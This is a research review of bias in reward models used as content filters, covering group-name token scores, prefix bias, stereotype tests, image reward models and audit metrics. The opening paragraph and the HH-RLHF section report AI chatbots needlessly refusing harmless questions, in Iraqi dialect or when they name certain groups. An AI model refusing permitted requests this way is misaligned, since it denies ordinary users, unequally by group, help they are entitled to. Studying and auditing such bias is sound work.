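Safety layers on current chatbots can also react to dialect. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some ordinary questions in that dialect as "violative cyber content" but refused none in Modern Standard Arabic. The other 26 systems tested refused no questions. Fable 5 answered almost all the remaining Iraqi questions correctly, so poor understanding of the dialect is unlikely to explain the refusals.

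## How reward models score mentions of identity groups

A moderation filter should allow posts that name a group, such as "A Muslim family opened a bakery on my street," and posts by its members, such as "I'm Muslim, so I fast during Ramadan." It should block posts that attack the group, such as one calling Muslims terrorists. But many toxicity detectors learned to treat a group's name itself as a sign of toxicity. Researchers have tested how reward models score group names and answers that seem to come from a member of a group. They have done very little work on attacks, and nobody seems to have compared all three kinds of post in one reward model.

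### Group names as one-word answers

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which Yang later used to test dialect words. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes, and these models have about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, depending on the base model. Scoring them all can reveal biases that an auditor would miss by testing only a list of suspicious words.

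Words such as "love" and "freedom" often scored highest. The lowest-scoring tokens varied more from model to model. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks". A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" scored second-lowest of its roughly 128,000 tokens.

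A low score here doesn't necessarily indicate bias, since any group of people is a strange answer to the question. Christian and colleagues therefore also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. Some group names scored low both times, whereas a model that had simply learned contempt for a group should score its name low as the best thing and high as the worst. In the smallest model, group names made up most of the 20 tokens with the lowest sum of the two scores, and "Jews" had the lowest of all.

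Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible. Group names probably appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to favor answers that avoid them. Toxicity detectors had much the same flaw. The researchers couldn't test this explanation because developers document their training data too poorly.

Some names could also score low on both questions because each answer would be offensive, even if the model doesn't penalize the word elsewhere. "Jews" as the answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" is antisemitic, and a reward model ought to score it low. "Whites" as the greatest thing ever sounds like white supremacism, and "Whites" and "Germans" were also among the smallest model's 20 lowest-scoring tokens. But this hardly explains the low score of "homosexuals", since calling homosexuals the greatest thing ever is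 odd but no worse than answering with a piece of broken code.

Group names stood out among the lowest combined scores in only about four of the ten models. In the others, the lowest-scoring items were mainly code, profanity or foreign-language fragments, and occasionally "Republicans" or "Democrats". Some of this variation may come from the base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that base models influence the values that reward models favour.

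The 2025 study also compared the ten models' rankings with people's. On the website EloEverything, users see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia, and choose the one they rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering about 7,500 items, and had the reward models score the same items as answers to a similar question. Human voters ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

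That gap is very large but hard to interpret. The 12,515 voters are probably not representative of the public, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. The two rankings also differ on things that no harmlessness training would target, such as "Electronics", which ranked 78th among the voters and 3,966th among the models. "Human sexual activity" fell from 45th to 5,913th, which fits the idea that the models avoid sensitive subjects in general. And one group's rank can't show a disparity between groups unless we also know how far "White people" fell.

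The biggest limitation of using single-word scores to predict a filter's errors is that people post sentences. A reward model scoring the word "Muslim" alone has no context to use, but in the example above, the mention of a bakery might well outweigh that word. Researchers could test this directly by scoring the template sentences that Jigsaw used on its toxicity classifiers, but no one seems to have published reward scores for them.

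### Answers that open with "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested how reward models score text written as if by a member of a group. They trained the models on public preference data, then added a short sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of an answer. They call it prefix bias when the addition changes which answer the model ranks higher.

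They measure it in two ways. Let $M(q, A, B)$ be 1 if the model ranks answer $A$ to question $q$ above answer $B$, and 0 otherwise. Auto-influence compares an answer with itself. Both copies are identical except for their openings, $p_1$ and $p_2$, so an unbiased model should choose each about half the time. The measure is the size of the deviation from one half, averaged over $N$ answers:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum M(q,\; p_1 + a,\; p_2 + a) - 0.5$$

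Cross-influence uses two different answers, of which people preferred $a_1$ to $a_2$. It measures how much the openings change the model's accuracy, compared with its accuracy $\text{acc}_0$ when neither answer has an opening:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum M(q,\; p_1 + a_1,\; p_2 + a_2) - \text{acc}_0$$

The main example is a model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on votes from Reddit's legal advice forum, part of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Without openings, it picked the more popular answer in 79% of pairs. The table shows the two measures converted to percentages.

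| Openings compared | First opening wins on identical answers | Accuracy, first opening on the better answer | Accuracy, first opening on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" / "I am a man" | 90.5% | 84.9% | 69.9% |
| "I am black" / "I am white" | 79.4% | 86.2% | 68.8% |
| "I am black" / "I am hispanic" | 81.9% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| "I am a woman" / none | 98.8% | 88.0% | 61.1% |
| "I am a man" / none | 93.0% | 80.7% | 75.4% |
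| "I am black" / none | 99.4% | 87.0% | 63.9% |
| "I am white" / none | 90.6% | 79.9% | 74.3% |

The win rates measure only how consistently an opening helps, and they can be high even when the advantage is tiny, because the answers are otherwise identical. "I am black" beat "I am hispanic" 82% of the time, but accuracy was about 77% regardless of which answer had which opening, so the advantage must have been very small. "I am black" beat "I am white" slightly less often, but swapping those two openings changed accuracy much more.

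If the model's margins between better and worse answers follow a normal distribution, the accuracies suggest that having "woman" on one answer and "man" on the other moved the margin by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. For "black" and "white", the shift was roughly 0.3 standard deviations. These effects are modest but large enough to change many close decisions.

Every opening, even "I am white", also scored higher than no opening. The model may partly reward any personal remark, perhaps because advice from people with relevant experience is popular. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a neutral opening such as "I am tall", which would have separated this effect from a response to race or gender.

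Six other base models trained on the same votes were similarly susceptible. The average deviation in win rate, which can be at most 0.5, was 0.36 to 0.48 for the gender openings and 0.32 to 0.48 for the race openings. The average change in accuracy was 2 to 14 percentage points.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

In some models, "blacks" scored near the bottom of the one-word test, but "I am black" scored higher than every alternative in the legal advice test. The two tests measure different things, since the name of a group is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, while "I am black" could be an ordinary start to a comment.

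The pattern also depends on the training data. When Kumar's team trained models on HH-RLHF, answers without an opening generally beat those with a gender opening, and "I am white" tended to beat "I am black". Language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so a claim to be a woman or a man is out of place there. That could explain why answers without an opening did better, but not why "I am white" tended to beat "I am black".

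The result for race is closer to that of the one-word test, whose models had probably also been trained on harmlessness data. But the evidence that harmlessness training is the cause is mixed. On the full HH-RLHF dataset, the openings changed accuracy by around 10 percentage points on average, but they changed it much less on the harmlessness part alone.

A developer therefore can't tell from the group alone whether a filter will be too lenient or too strict. With the legal advice model, a harmful post might get through more easily if it began with "I am a woman", and anyone could add that sentence. With a model trained on HH-RLHF, a harmless post would be more likely to fall below the cut-off if it began with "I am black" than if it began with "I am white".

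Neither study gives a rate for such errors. Kumar's models compare two answers in a single input, which a filter for individual posts can't do. The researchers note that leaving the second answer blank produces a score for the first, but they don't report prefix bias for these scores.

### Stereotypes in full sentences

Stereotype tests use whole sentences, so they are a little closer to real posts. In one example from BBQ, a widely used test, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless an extra sentence says that the Christian confessed. StereoSet gives a sentence such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East" and three possible continuations. One describes him as a pacifist, another as a probable terrorist, and the third is an irrelevant remark about a dog.

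In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) ran both tests on seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. On BBQ, the Beaver reward model and Open Assistant's DeBERTa model tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while Open Assistant's two Pythia models tended to favour "unknown". Beaver never scored "unknown" highest, which fits its low scores for refusals on RewardBench. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

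The two tests gave conflicting results about which models were biased. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ but usually scored the stereotype highest on StereoSet. Beaver scored each of StereoSet's three continuations highest about equally often, including the irrelevant one. Elle reasonably suspects that some of the smaller models didn't understand the sentences well enough to show a stereotype. Describing a demographic group in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias, and with some models it increased the preference for stereotypes.

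Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, most of them newer, and looked closely at five. On StereoSet, Skywork-8B's biases largely cancelled out in the total. It scored the stereotype above its opposite in 51% of all pairs, close to an even split, but the figure was 64% for pairs about gender, 58% for occupations, 43% for race and 40% for religion.

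Other models showed a similar pattern for gender and occupation. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none favoured the opposite in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite. The seven that favoured the opposite ranked highest on RewardBench among the models with a published score.

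A second test, WinoGender, swaps the pronouns in otherwise identical sentences. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM was almost exactly neutral. On StereoSet, however, ArmoRM favored gender stereotypes in 67% of pairs, the highest rate of the five models, so an audit using only WinoGender would have missed this bias.

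A reward model may seem to avoid stereotypes only because it favours irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped but coherent one in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, that figure fell to about 13%, and the model began to favour stereotypes overall. A developer who writes their own prompt for forum posts could therefore change the size or even the direction of a bias without noticing.

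Most of these sentences wouldn't concern a moderator, who has no reason to block a text about a male engineer even if a reward model scores it above the same text about a female one. But the results show that reward models' scores depend on which group a sentence is about, even when both versions make sense.

### Reward models for images

Developers of image generators also use reward models, for example to filter out harmful or poor pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) tested how these models score sets of similar images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two popular models, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of White people highest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". Another model, VQAScore, ranked them highest for positive prompts and significantly lower for negative ones.

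The models also gave higher scores to men in occupations where most workers are men, and to women where most are women. The matched images sometimes differed in other details, such as earrings or the background, but the patterns recurred across three datasets, so these details are unlikely to explain all of them. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that selecting images with these models amounts to applying "a demographically skewed filter".

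Versions of the same model can behave differently. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compared image reward models with CLIP, a general model for matching images and text. Adding HPS version 2.0 caused a large average change in the preference between genders, while version 2.1 and another model, PickScore, caused no significant change. These results show that similar problems can arise in another medium, but not how a text reward model would score a post.

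### Attacks on a group

Catching attacks matters most for a moderation filter, but there is the least evidence on whether reward models would do this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez come closest to testing it, with a set of 1,183 pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Discrimination was the weakest of five risk categories for four of their five main models. ArmoRM and Eurus-RM-7B each scored the safe answer higher in only 76% of the discrimination pairs, compared with more than 90% in their best categories.

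These are comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and "discrimination" can cover more than insults, so the figure isn't an error rate for hateful posts.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) tested whether the target of an attack affects its score. It used 15,600 pairs of stigmatising texts that differed in whether the target was a transgender or nonbinary identity or a binary one. Pythia 2.8B, a small chatbot trained with DPO, gave the text about transgender or nonbinary people the higher reward in 57.7% of pairs, a small but clear difference from the 50% or so expected if the target had no effect. A filter built on these scores might let slightly more abuse of transgender and nonbinary people through, but the study measured a chatbot's implicit reward and doesn't show whether either text would pass a given cut-off.

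A proper test would need to include replies that quote an attack to condemn it. Toxicity detectors often flag such replies, and reward models could have the same problem, since they marked down explanations of hateful posts in the *HARM* tests.

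## Where the biases come from

A reward model could pick up a bias against AAL or group names from its raters, from the answers they compared, or from its base model. Developers need to know which source it came from, because hiring different raters won't remove a bias that was already in the base model.

### The raters

Most developers publish little about who labelled their preference data. Mire and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the raters don't represent the people who use chatbots, but too little information is public to test this. They name one exception, PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. According to Elle, PRISM covers nine characteristics of its participants, including race, religion, region and English proficiency.

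The raters' choices are easier to examine. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that won the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and judged each on its own. The chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing stray symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and won only because the alternative was worse. These shares are approximate because only one person read each conversation. But if nearly half of the winners were harmful, the raters' choices are a poor guide to what they would have wanted a filter to block.

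Mire and colleagues could trace the training data of 13 reward models, at least six of which were trained on some version of UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates the answers. If the rating model has the bias against AAL that Kondapally and colleagues found in language models, it might choose a WME answer over an AAL one because of dialect. Such choices must be rare, though, because chatbots write most of the answers in preference data, nearly always in WME.

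The evidence on human prejudice comes mainly from toxicity labeling, where workers judged tweets differently when they were told the likely dialect. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with pairs of chatbot answers. Recruiting more speakers of African American Language (AAL) as annotators might not make a reward model neutral between dialects, because the AAL speakers in Finch's study trusted a chatbot less when it wrote in AAL.

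Elle looked for evidence of who the raters were in the scores of seven finished reward models. The study turned opinion surveys on subjects such as politics and science into multiple-choice prompts, then compared the models' scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The groups ranked similarly by how closely they matched each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. But shared training data or similar base models could also make the rankings similar, so the similarity doesn't show who the raters were.

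### How little AAL the data contains

To estimate how much AAL is in reward models' training data, Mire and colleagues took up to 30,000 examples from each public preference dataset and scored them with the same statistical dialect model they had used on their test texts. The average AAL score of the training data was between 0.05 and 0.08 for each of the 13 reward models, about the same as for the original WME answers in RewardBench and far below the score of human-written AAL.

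The preference data may contain almost no AAL despite these scores of 5% to 8%, because the dialect model gave even the human-written WME texts a higher average. Base models have also seen little AAL. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

Mire and colleagues suggest that this scarcity partly explains why reward models were less accurate on translated answers. That is plausible, but scarcity is a weaker explanation for a preference between dialects, because a model trained on very little AAL should score it less reliably, which could push the scores up or down. Scarcity also cannot explain why reward models differ so much from each other. Five of the 13 had training data with the same average of 0.06, yet their effect sizes on human-written pairs ranged from −0.65 (favouring AAL) to 0.25 (favouring WME).

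### Group names in harmlessness data

The researchers who ran the one-word tests suspected that reward models score group names low because those names appear more often in rejected answers. Training on comparisons makes it important where a name appears. Take a very simple reward model that adds up a weight for every word in an answer. If a group's name has weight $w$ and appears $n_c$ times in the chosen answer and $n_r$ times in the rejected one, a training step changes the weight in proportion to

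$$\big(1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)\,(n_c - n_r)$$

The weight falls only if the name appears more often in the rejected answer than in the preferred one. It stays the same if the name appears equally often in both, or only in the prompt. Real reward models are more flexible, and could also learn that evasive answers tend to be preferred when the prompt names a group.

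No one seems to have published a count of group names in chosen and rejected answers. Chehbouni and colleagues came closest by counting how often 50 identity terms appear in the prompts of HH-RLHF. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part.

They then used DPO to train three small language models on three versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, all of HH-RLHF, and HH-RLHF without the conversations whose prompts contained any of the 50 terms. The table shows how often the resulting chatbots refused XSTest questions.

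| Base model | Questions | Helpfulness data only | All of HH-RLHF | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | harmless | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | harmless | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | harmless | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

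Removing the identity terms reduced needless refusals for two of the three models. It also left less harmlessness data to learn from, which may explain part of the drop, since refusals of unsafe questions fell too. Removing the same number of random conversations would have tested this, but Chehbouni and colleagues report no such test.

The differences between groups are harder to explain away. In a second test, the researchers put each of the 50 terms into the same set of questions about discrimination. The GPT-2 chatbot trained on all of HH-RLHF refused 92% of the harmless questions when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". (A program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it probably also counted some apologies for not understanding.)

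This is fairly good evidence that training on HH-RLHF can link some groups to refusals, at least in small chatbots. In a reward model, the same link would raise the score of a refusal whenever the prompt named one of these groups. It wouldn't necessarily lower the score of a forum post that named the group, because the filter would score the post as an answer, not as a prompt.

### Values inherited from the base model

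Christian and colleagues (2026) compared ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words for relationships, such as "love" and "family", higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43.

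The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assigned to these words, even in the versions without instruction training, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

Public reward models also differ in their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. On a second collection, the researchers varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and concluded that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 or more.

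A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured relationship words more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed clearly from both of the others even after training on 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, were still far apart after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

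Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. Full training might move a reward model further from its base. They measured only values such as freedom and love, not dialect or group bias. Their study shows that a base model's leanings can survive preference training, but it is an inference that a leaning against AAL would too.

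### Dialect prejudice in language models

There is good evidence that language models have such a leaning. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matched texts in AAL and WME and measured how strongly the models associated various adjectives with each speaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarises the results. Most of the models associated AAL with traits more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when a text named the speaker's race. Larger models were no less prejudiced, and training on human feedback mostly hid the prejudice, widening the gap between the models' open and covert stereotypes.

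Abdullah and Orji ran a similar test on ten open models, using 260 matched sentences and adjectives that might describe a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten models associated AAL more strongly with negative adjectives for roommates, and nine did for neighbours. But the effects were small, averaging 0.18 for negative adjectives across the three settings. They were only modestly larger than the differences the researchers found when they replaced the dialect texts with trivial statements, such as liking red or blue.

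Some of the effect may reflect unfamiliarity more than prejudice. AAL made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable descriptions of a roommate, which a coherent stereotype wouldn't do. AAL's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was also 3.4 times that of standard English. Across the varieties tested, including two from Nigeria, average perplexity correlated at 0.92 with negative associations. That correlation rests on only four averages, one per variety, but it fits the scarcity of AAL in models' training text.

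Kondapally's team found larger effects in the three models it tested. It also found that stating a tweet's dialect worsened the ratings of AAL, whereas stating the speaker's race had made Hofmann's models more favourable. A dialect label and a racial label may call up different associations.

Only five of the 12 ordinary reward models in Mire's audit scored human-written AAL lower, though most should have if base models passed this prejudice on directly. The audit also includes comparisons between models that share a base model or preference data. In the table, positive effect sizes mean that WME scored higher.

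| Reward model | Base model | Preference data | Translated answers | Human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B | mixture A | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline | Gemma 2B | mixture A | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Llama 3 8B | mixture B | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Llama 3 8B | mixture B plus OffsetBias data | 0.68 | 0.25 |

RM-Mistral-7B and the Gemma model were trained on the same preference data but had opposite biases on human-written texts. Their base models could be the reason, although the two also differ in size and developer. FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM have the same base model, and their listed training data differs only in that OffsetBias-RM also used a dataset designed to reduce other biases in AI evaluators. OffsetBias-RM had a much stronger preference for human-written WME.

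Two other ordinary reward models in the audit also started from Llama 3 8B. Across all four, the effect sizes on human-written texts ranged from −0.26 to 0.25, nearly the full range for the 12 ordinary models. A developer therefore can't predict from the base model alone how a reward model will treat AAL.

### Prefix bias and the training data

For openings such as "I am a woman", the evidence points more clearly to the preference data. Kumar and colleagues trained seven base models, and all of them ended up with prefix bias. Before training, when asked which of two responses was better, each model had its own pattern of preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly favoured "I am white" over "I am hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on Reddit votes, the models converged on similar preferences, generally for "I am a woman" and "I am black". The convergence was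 stronger for gender than for race.

The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the data. They measured preferences differently before and after training, which could account for some of the change. But this difference in measurement can't explain why models trained on HH-RLHF developed a different pattern from those trained on Reddit votes. The HH-RLHF pattern, like the Reddit one, was broadly similar across base models.

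Each Reddit dataset had only about 10,000 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 pairs that Christian and colleagues needed. Fewer examples were likely enough partly because people on Reddit often mention who they are when giving advice, so the votes bear directly on such remarks. Few pairs in a general preference dataset depend on a choice between freedom and love. If this is right, a base model's leanings persist mostly where the preference data has little bearing on them. Preference data contains hardly any AAL, so dialect bias would come from the base model more than prefix bias does. The wide spread among the Llama 3 models suggests that other effects of training on preference data, perhaps a preference for formal writing, also influence how a reward model scores AAL.

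### Comparison with toxicity detectors

Toxicity detectors and reward models both learn from data in which some groups appear mostly in hostile or sensitive contexts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) attributes the detectors' errors with identity terms to this skew, but cautions that a model's sensitivity to groups is hard to separate from the make-up of its dataset. A detector can pick up the skew from how often a group's name appears in toxic comments, whereas a reward model can pick it up only from differences between chosen and rejected answers.

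Detectors and reward models have almost opposite problems with AAL. Many detectors were trained on tweets that included plenty of AAL, but people who may have misread it labelled much of it offensive. Preference data contains too little AAL for mislabelling to explain much of the bias in reward models, and when language models both write and judge the answers, AAL speakers take part in neither step.

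Like reward models, guard models start from general-purpose language models and can inherit their biases. But a filter can be biased without a base model. Davidson's simple word-counting classifiers had none, and they still flagged Black-aligned tweets more often.

A detector's bias could also reach a reward model indirectly. If developers used the detector to clean a base model's training text, a reward model built on that base model could treat AAL as unfamiliar even if its own preference data were fair. No study seems to have traced a bias through all of these steps.

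## How to audit a reward model used as a filter

A developer can find out whether a filter treats groups unequally without knowing where the bias came from. The developer runs the filter, set up exactly as it will be used, on texts that people have already agreed should be allowed or blocked, and counts its mistakes for each group. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a reward model, so an auditor has to borrow methods from studies of toxicity detectors and language models.

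### Fixing the filter

The auditor first records everything that could change a decision: the exact version of the reward model, the prompt it receives with each text, any limit on length, and the cut-off score. The prompt needs particular care on a forum, because the developer has to invent it and its wording affects the scores. If the deployed filter puts "Write a comment about this article" before every post, the audit has to do the same.

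The developer should set the cut-off before anyone scores the test texts. Otherwise someone could easily pick, even unintentionally, a cut-off at which the gap between groups happens to be small. The auditor also needs the written policy the filter is supposed to enforce, because an insult that breaks the rules of a children's game might be acceptable on a political forum.

The same text can get slightly different scores on different runs, for example because the hardware processes it alongside other texts. This affects only decisions close to the cut-off, which are the ones an audit of blocking depends on. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, checked for this in an audit of twelve models for automated decisions, a type that vendors offer for content moderation among other tasks. They reran ten of their setups with the test items in a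 different order and batch size. An auditor of a reward model could do this with a few hundred texts and count how many decisions change.

### Four sets of test texts

Software can translate thousands of texts, including prompts and chatbot answers, from WME into AAL, so translated pairs are the cheapest way to test a filter on the kind of text that reward models learned to score. They can show that rewriting a text changes the filter's decision, but not that AAL caused the change, because the filter may be reacting to translation errors. AAL speakers should read a sample and discard pairs that sound wrong or differ in meaning. The auditor can also add random typos to the WME texts, as Kim and colleagues did in their test of image filters. If the filter blocks the misspelled WME about as often as the AAL, unusual spelling probably explains the gap between the AAL and the original WME.

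Pairs written by people avoid the software's errors. The 2,365 pairs that Mire and colleagues used are a good start, but in most of them the WME version is the rewritten one, so a penalty for awkward rewriting could be mistaken for a preference for AAL. The auditor should therefore add pairs in which AAL speakers rewrote posts originally written in WME. People also have to label the pairs as acceptable or harmful, because the collection doesn't include those labels. Even then, the results would apply to social media posts and would be weak evidence about chatbot answers.

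To test identity terms, the auditor puts many group names into the same harmless and harmful sentences. The harmless ones should include reclaimed slurs and replies that quote an attack to condemn it, which toxicity detectors often misclassified in HateCheck. The harmful ones should include attacks without slurs. This test can show that a particular word changes the decision, but not how often that happens on a real forum. People also need to check every combination, because swapping the name can change the meaning, as when "gay pride", a celebration, becomes the far-right slogan "white pride".

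To measure how often the filter makes mistakes in use, an auditor needs natural texts sampled from what the filter will receive. Several members of the group concerned should label each text for harm, since outsiders may misread it. The sample has to include posts that the filter allows, or the auditor can't find false negatives. Harmful posts are rare on most forums, so the auditor can label a larger share of the low-scoring posts than of the others, then weight the results to match the forum's mix.

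In natural texts, different groups write about different things. If the filter blocks acceptable posts more often when they are in AAL, the topics could be the reason, and only matched pairs can rule that out.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of Perspective on template sentences and real comments. The same groups came out worst in both tests, but the real comments revealed more bias. To find comments about each group, the researchers had people label the identities referred to in 450,000 comments. This caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for group names would have missed.

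### Error rates and AUC

For each group $g$, the auditor calculates two error rates from the filter's decisions:

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{acceptable texts blocked}}{\text{all acceptable texts}}, \qquad \text{FNR}_g = \frac{\text{harmful texts allowed}}{\text{all harmful texts}}$$

The share of all texts blocked is a poor measure of bias. In Borkan's data, raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of the comments that referred to gay people, so even a perfect filter would block comments that referred to gay people more than three times as often as comments overall.

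*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* lists two summary measures, the false positive and false negative equality differences. Each adds up how far every group's rate is from the overall rate. The sums make it easy to compare two filters but don't show which groups the errors affect most, so the auditor should also report each group's rates.

Error rates describe a single cut-off. To check whether any single cut-off could work for every group, Borkan and colleagues use three versions of AUC, the chance that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one. The versions differ in whether the harmful and harmless texts come from the group being checked or from the background (all the other texts). Higher scores must mean more harm, so an auditor of a reward model first has to reverse the sign of every score.

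| Measure | Harmful texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the model separates the group's harmful and harmless texts poorly |
| BPSN AUC | the background | the group | likely false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | the group | the background | likely false negatives for the group |

(BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", with "positive" meaning harmful, and BNSP for the reverse.)

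The first version of Perspective shows why an audit needs more than one AUC metric. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", it had a nearly perfect subgroup AUC (0.98) and BNSP AUC (1.0). But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so harmless sentences with the word scored as more toxic than toxic sentences without it more often than not. A cut-off that suited the other sentences would have blocked many harmless sentences containing the word. After Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91.

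A smaller shift in scores can leave all three AUCs almost untouched. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares harmless texts only with harmless texts, or harmful only with harmful. If $h$ is the harm score, the gap for harmless texts is

$$\text{AEG}_g = P\big(h_{\text{group}} > h_{\text{background}}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group of sentences tends to score higher. For "black", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.99 in the first version of Perspective to 1.0 in the later one, but the gap also rose, from 0.26 to 0.32. Harmless sentences with this word tended to score as more toxic than other harmless sentences, though nearly always below the toxic ones. Whether this leads to wrongful blocking depends on the cut-off. Borkan and colleagues warn that none of their measures guarantees similar results at every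 cut-off, so they can't replace the error rates.

### Pairwise accuracy and average rewards

Studies of reward models usually report pairwise accuracy or average rewards. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal a fixed penalty on African American Language (AAL), because the penalty cancels out when both answers to a prompt are in AAL. A filter with a cut-off would still block AAL more often.

A filter can block acceptable texts from two groups at different rates even when their average scores are the same. Suppose one group's scores have 1.5 times the standard deviation of the other's. If both follow a normal distribution, a cut-off that blocks 5% of acceptable texts from the group with the narrower spread blocks 13.6% of those from the group with the wider one.

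Unequal averages can also be hard to interpret, as a study of academic writing illustrates. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) wanted to test reward models without assuming that all groups ask chatbots the same questions. They treated eight academic fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology, as occupational groups and collected 2,000 paper abstracts from each. Eight reward models scored each abstract as a response to a prompt that gave the paper's title and asked for an abstract. Because experts wrote all the abstracts, the researchers expected a fair model to give every field the same average score.

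In every model, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different average scores. But with 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that an abstract's field accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores in ArmoRM, which scored the fields most evenly, and about 18% in the least even model.

Calling this unfairness to people is a stretch, because the models scored texts about inflation or proteins. The results don't show how they would treat an economist or a biologist who asked for a recipe. Song and colleagues also assume, without checking, that the abstracts in all fields were equally good answers. Titles and abstracts differ in length and style between fields, and both affect reward model scores. The study also had no harmful texts and no cut-off, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

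The study's measure of the size of the disparity is also flawed because it divides the largest difference between two fields by the model's average score, and reward scores have no fixed zero. If the highest and lowest fields average 2 and 1 and the overall average is 1.5, the disparity is 67%. Adding 10 to every score changes no ranking but cuts the disparity to 9%. The study's values ranged up to 263%, and the value for one model was −112% because its average score was below zero.

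Song and colleagues conclude from this measure that the two models ranked highest on RewardBench were also the fairest. But one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, had the second-largest differences between fields relative to the spread of scores within each field, a comparison that doesn't depend on where zero falls on the score scale.

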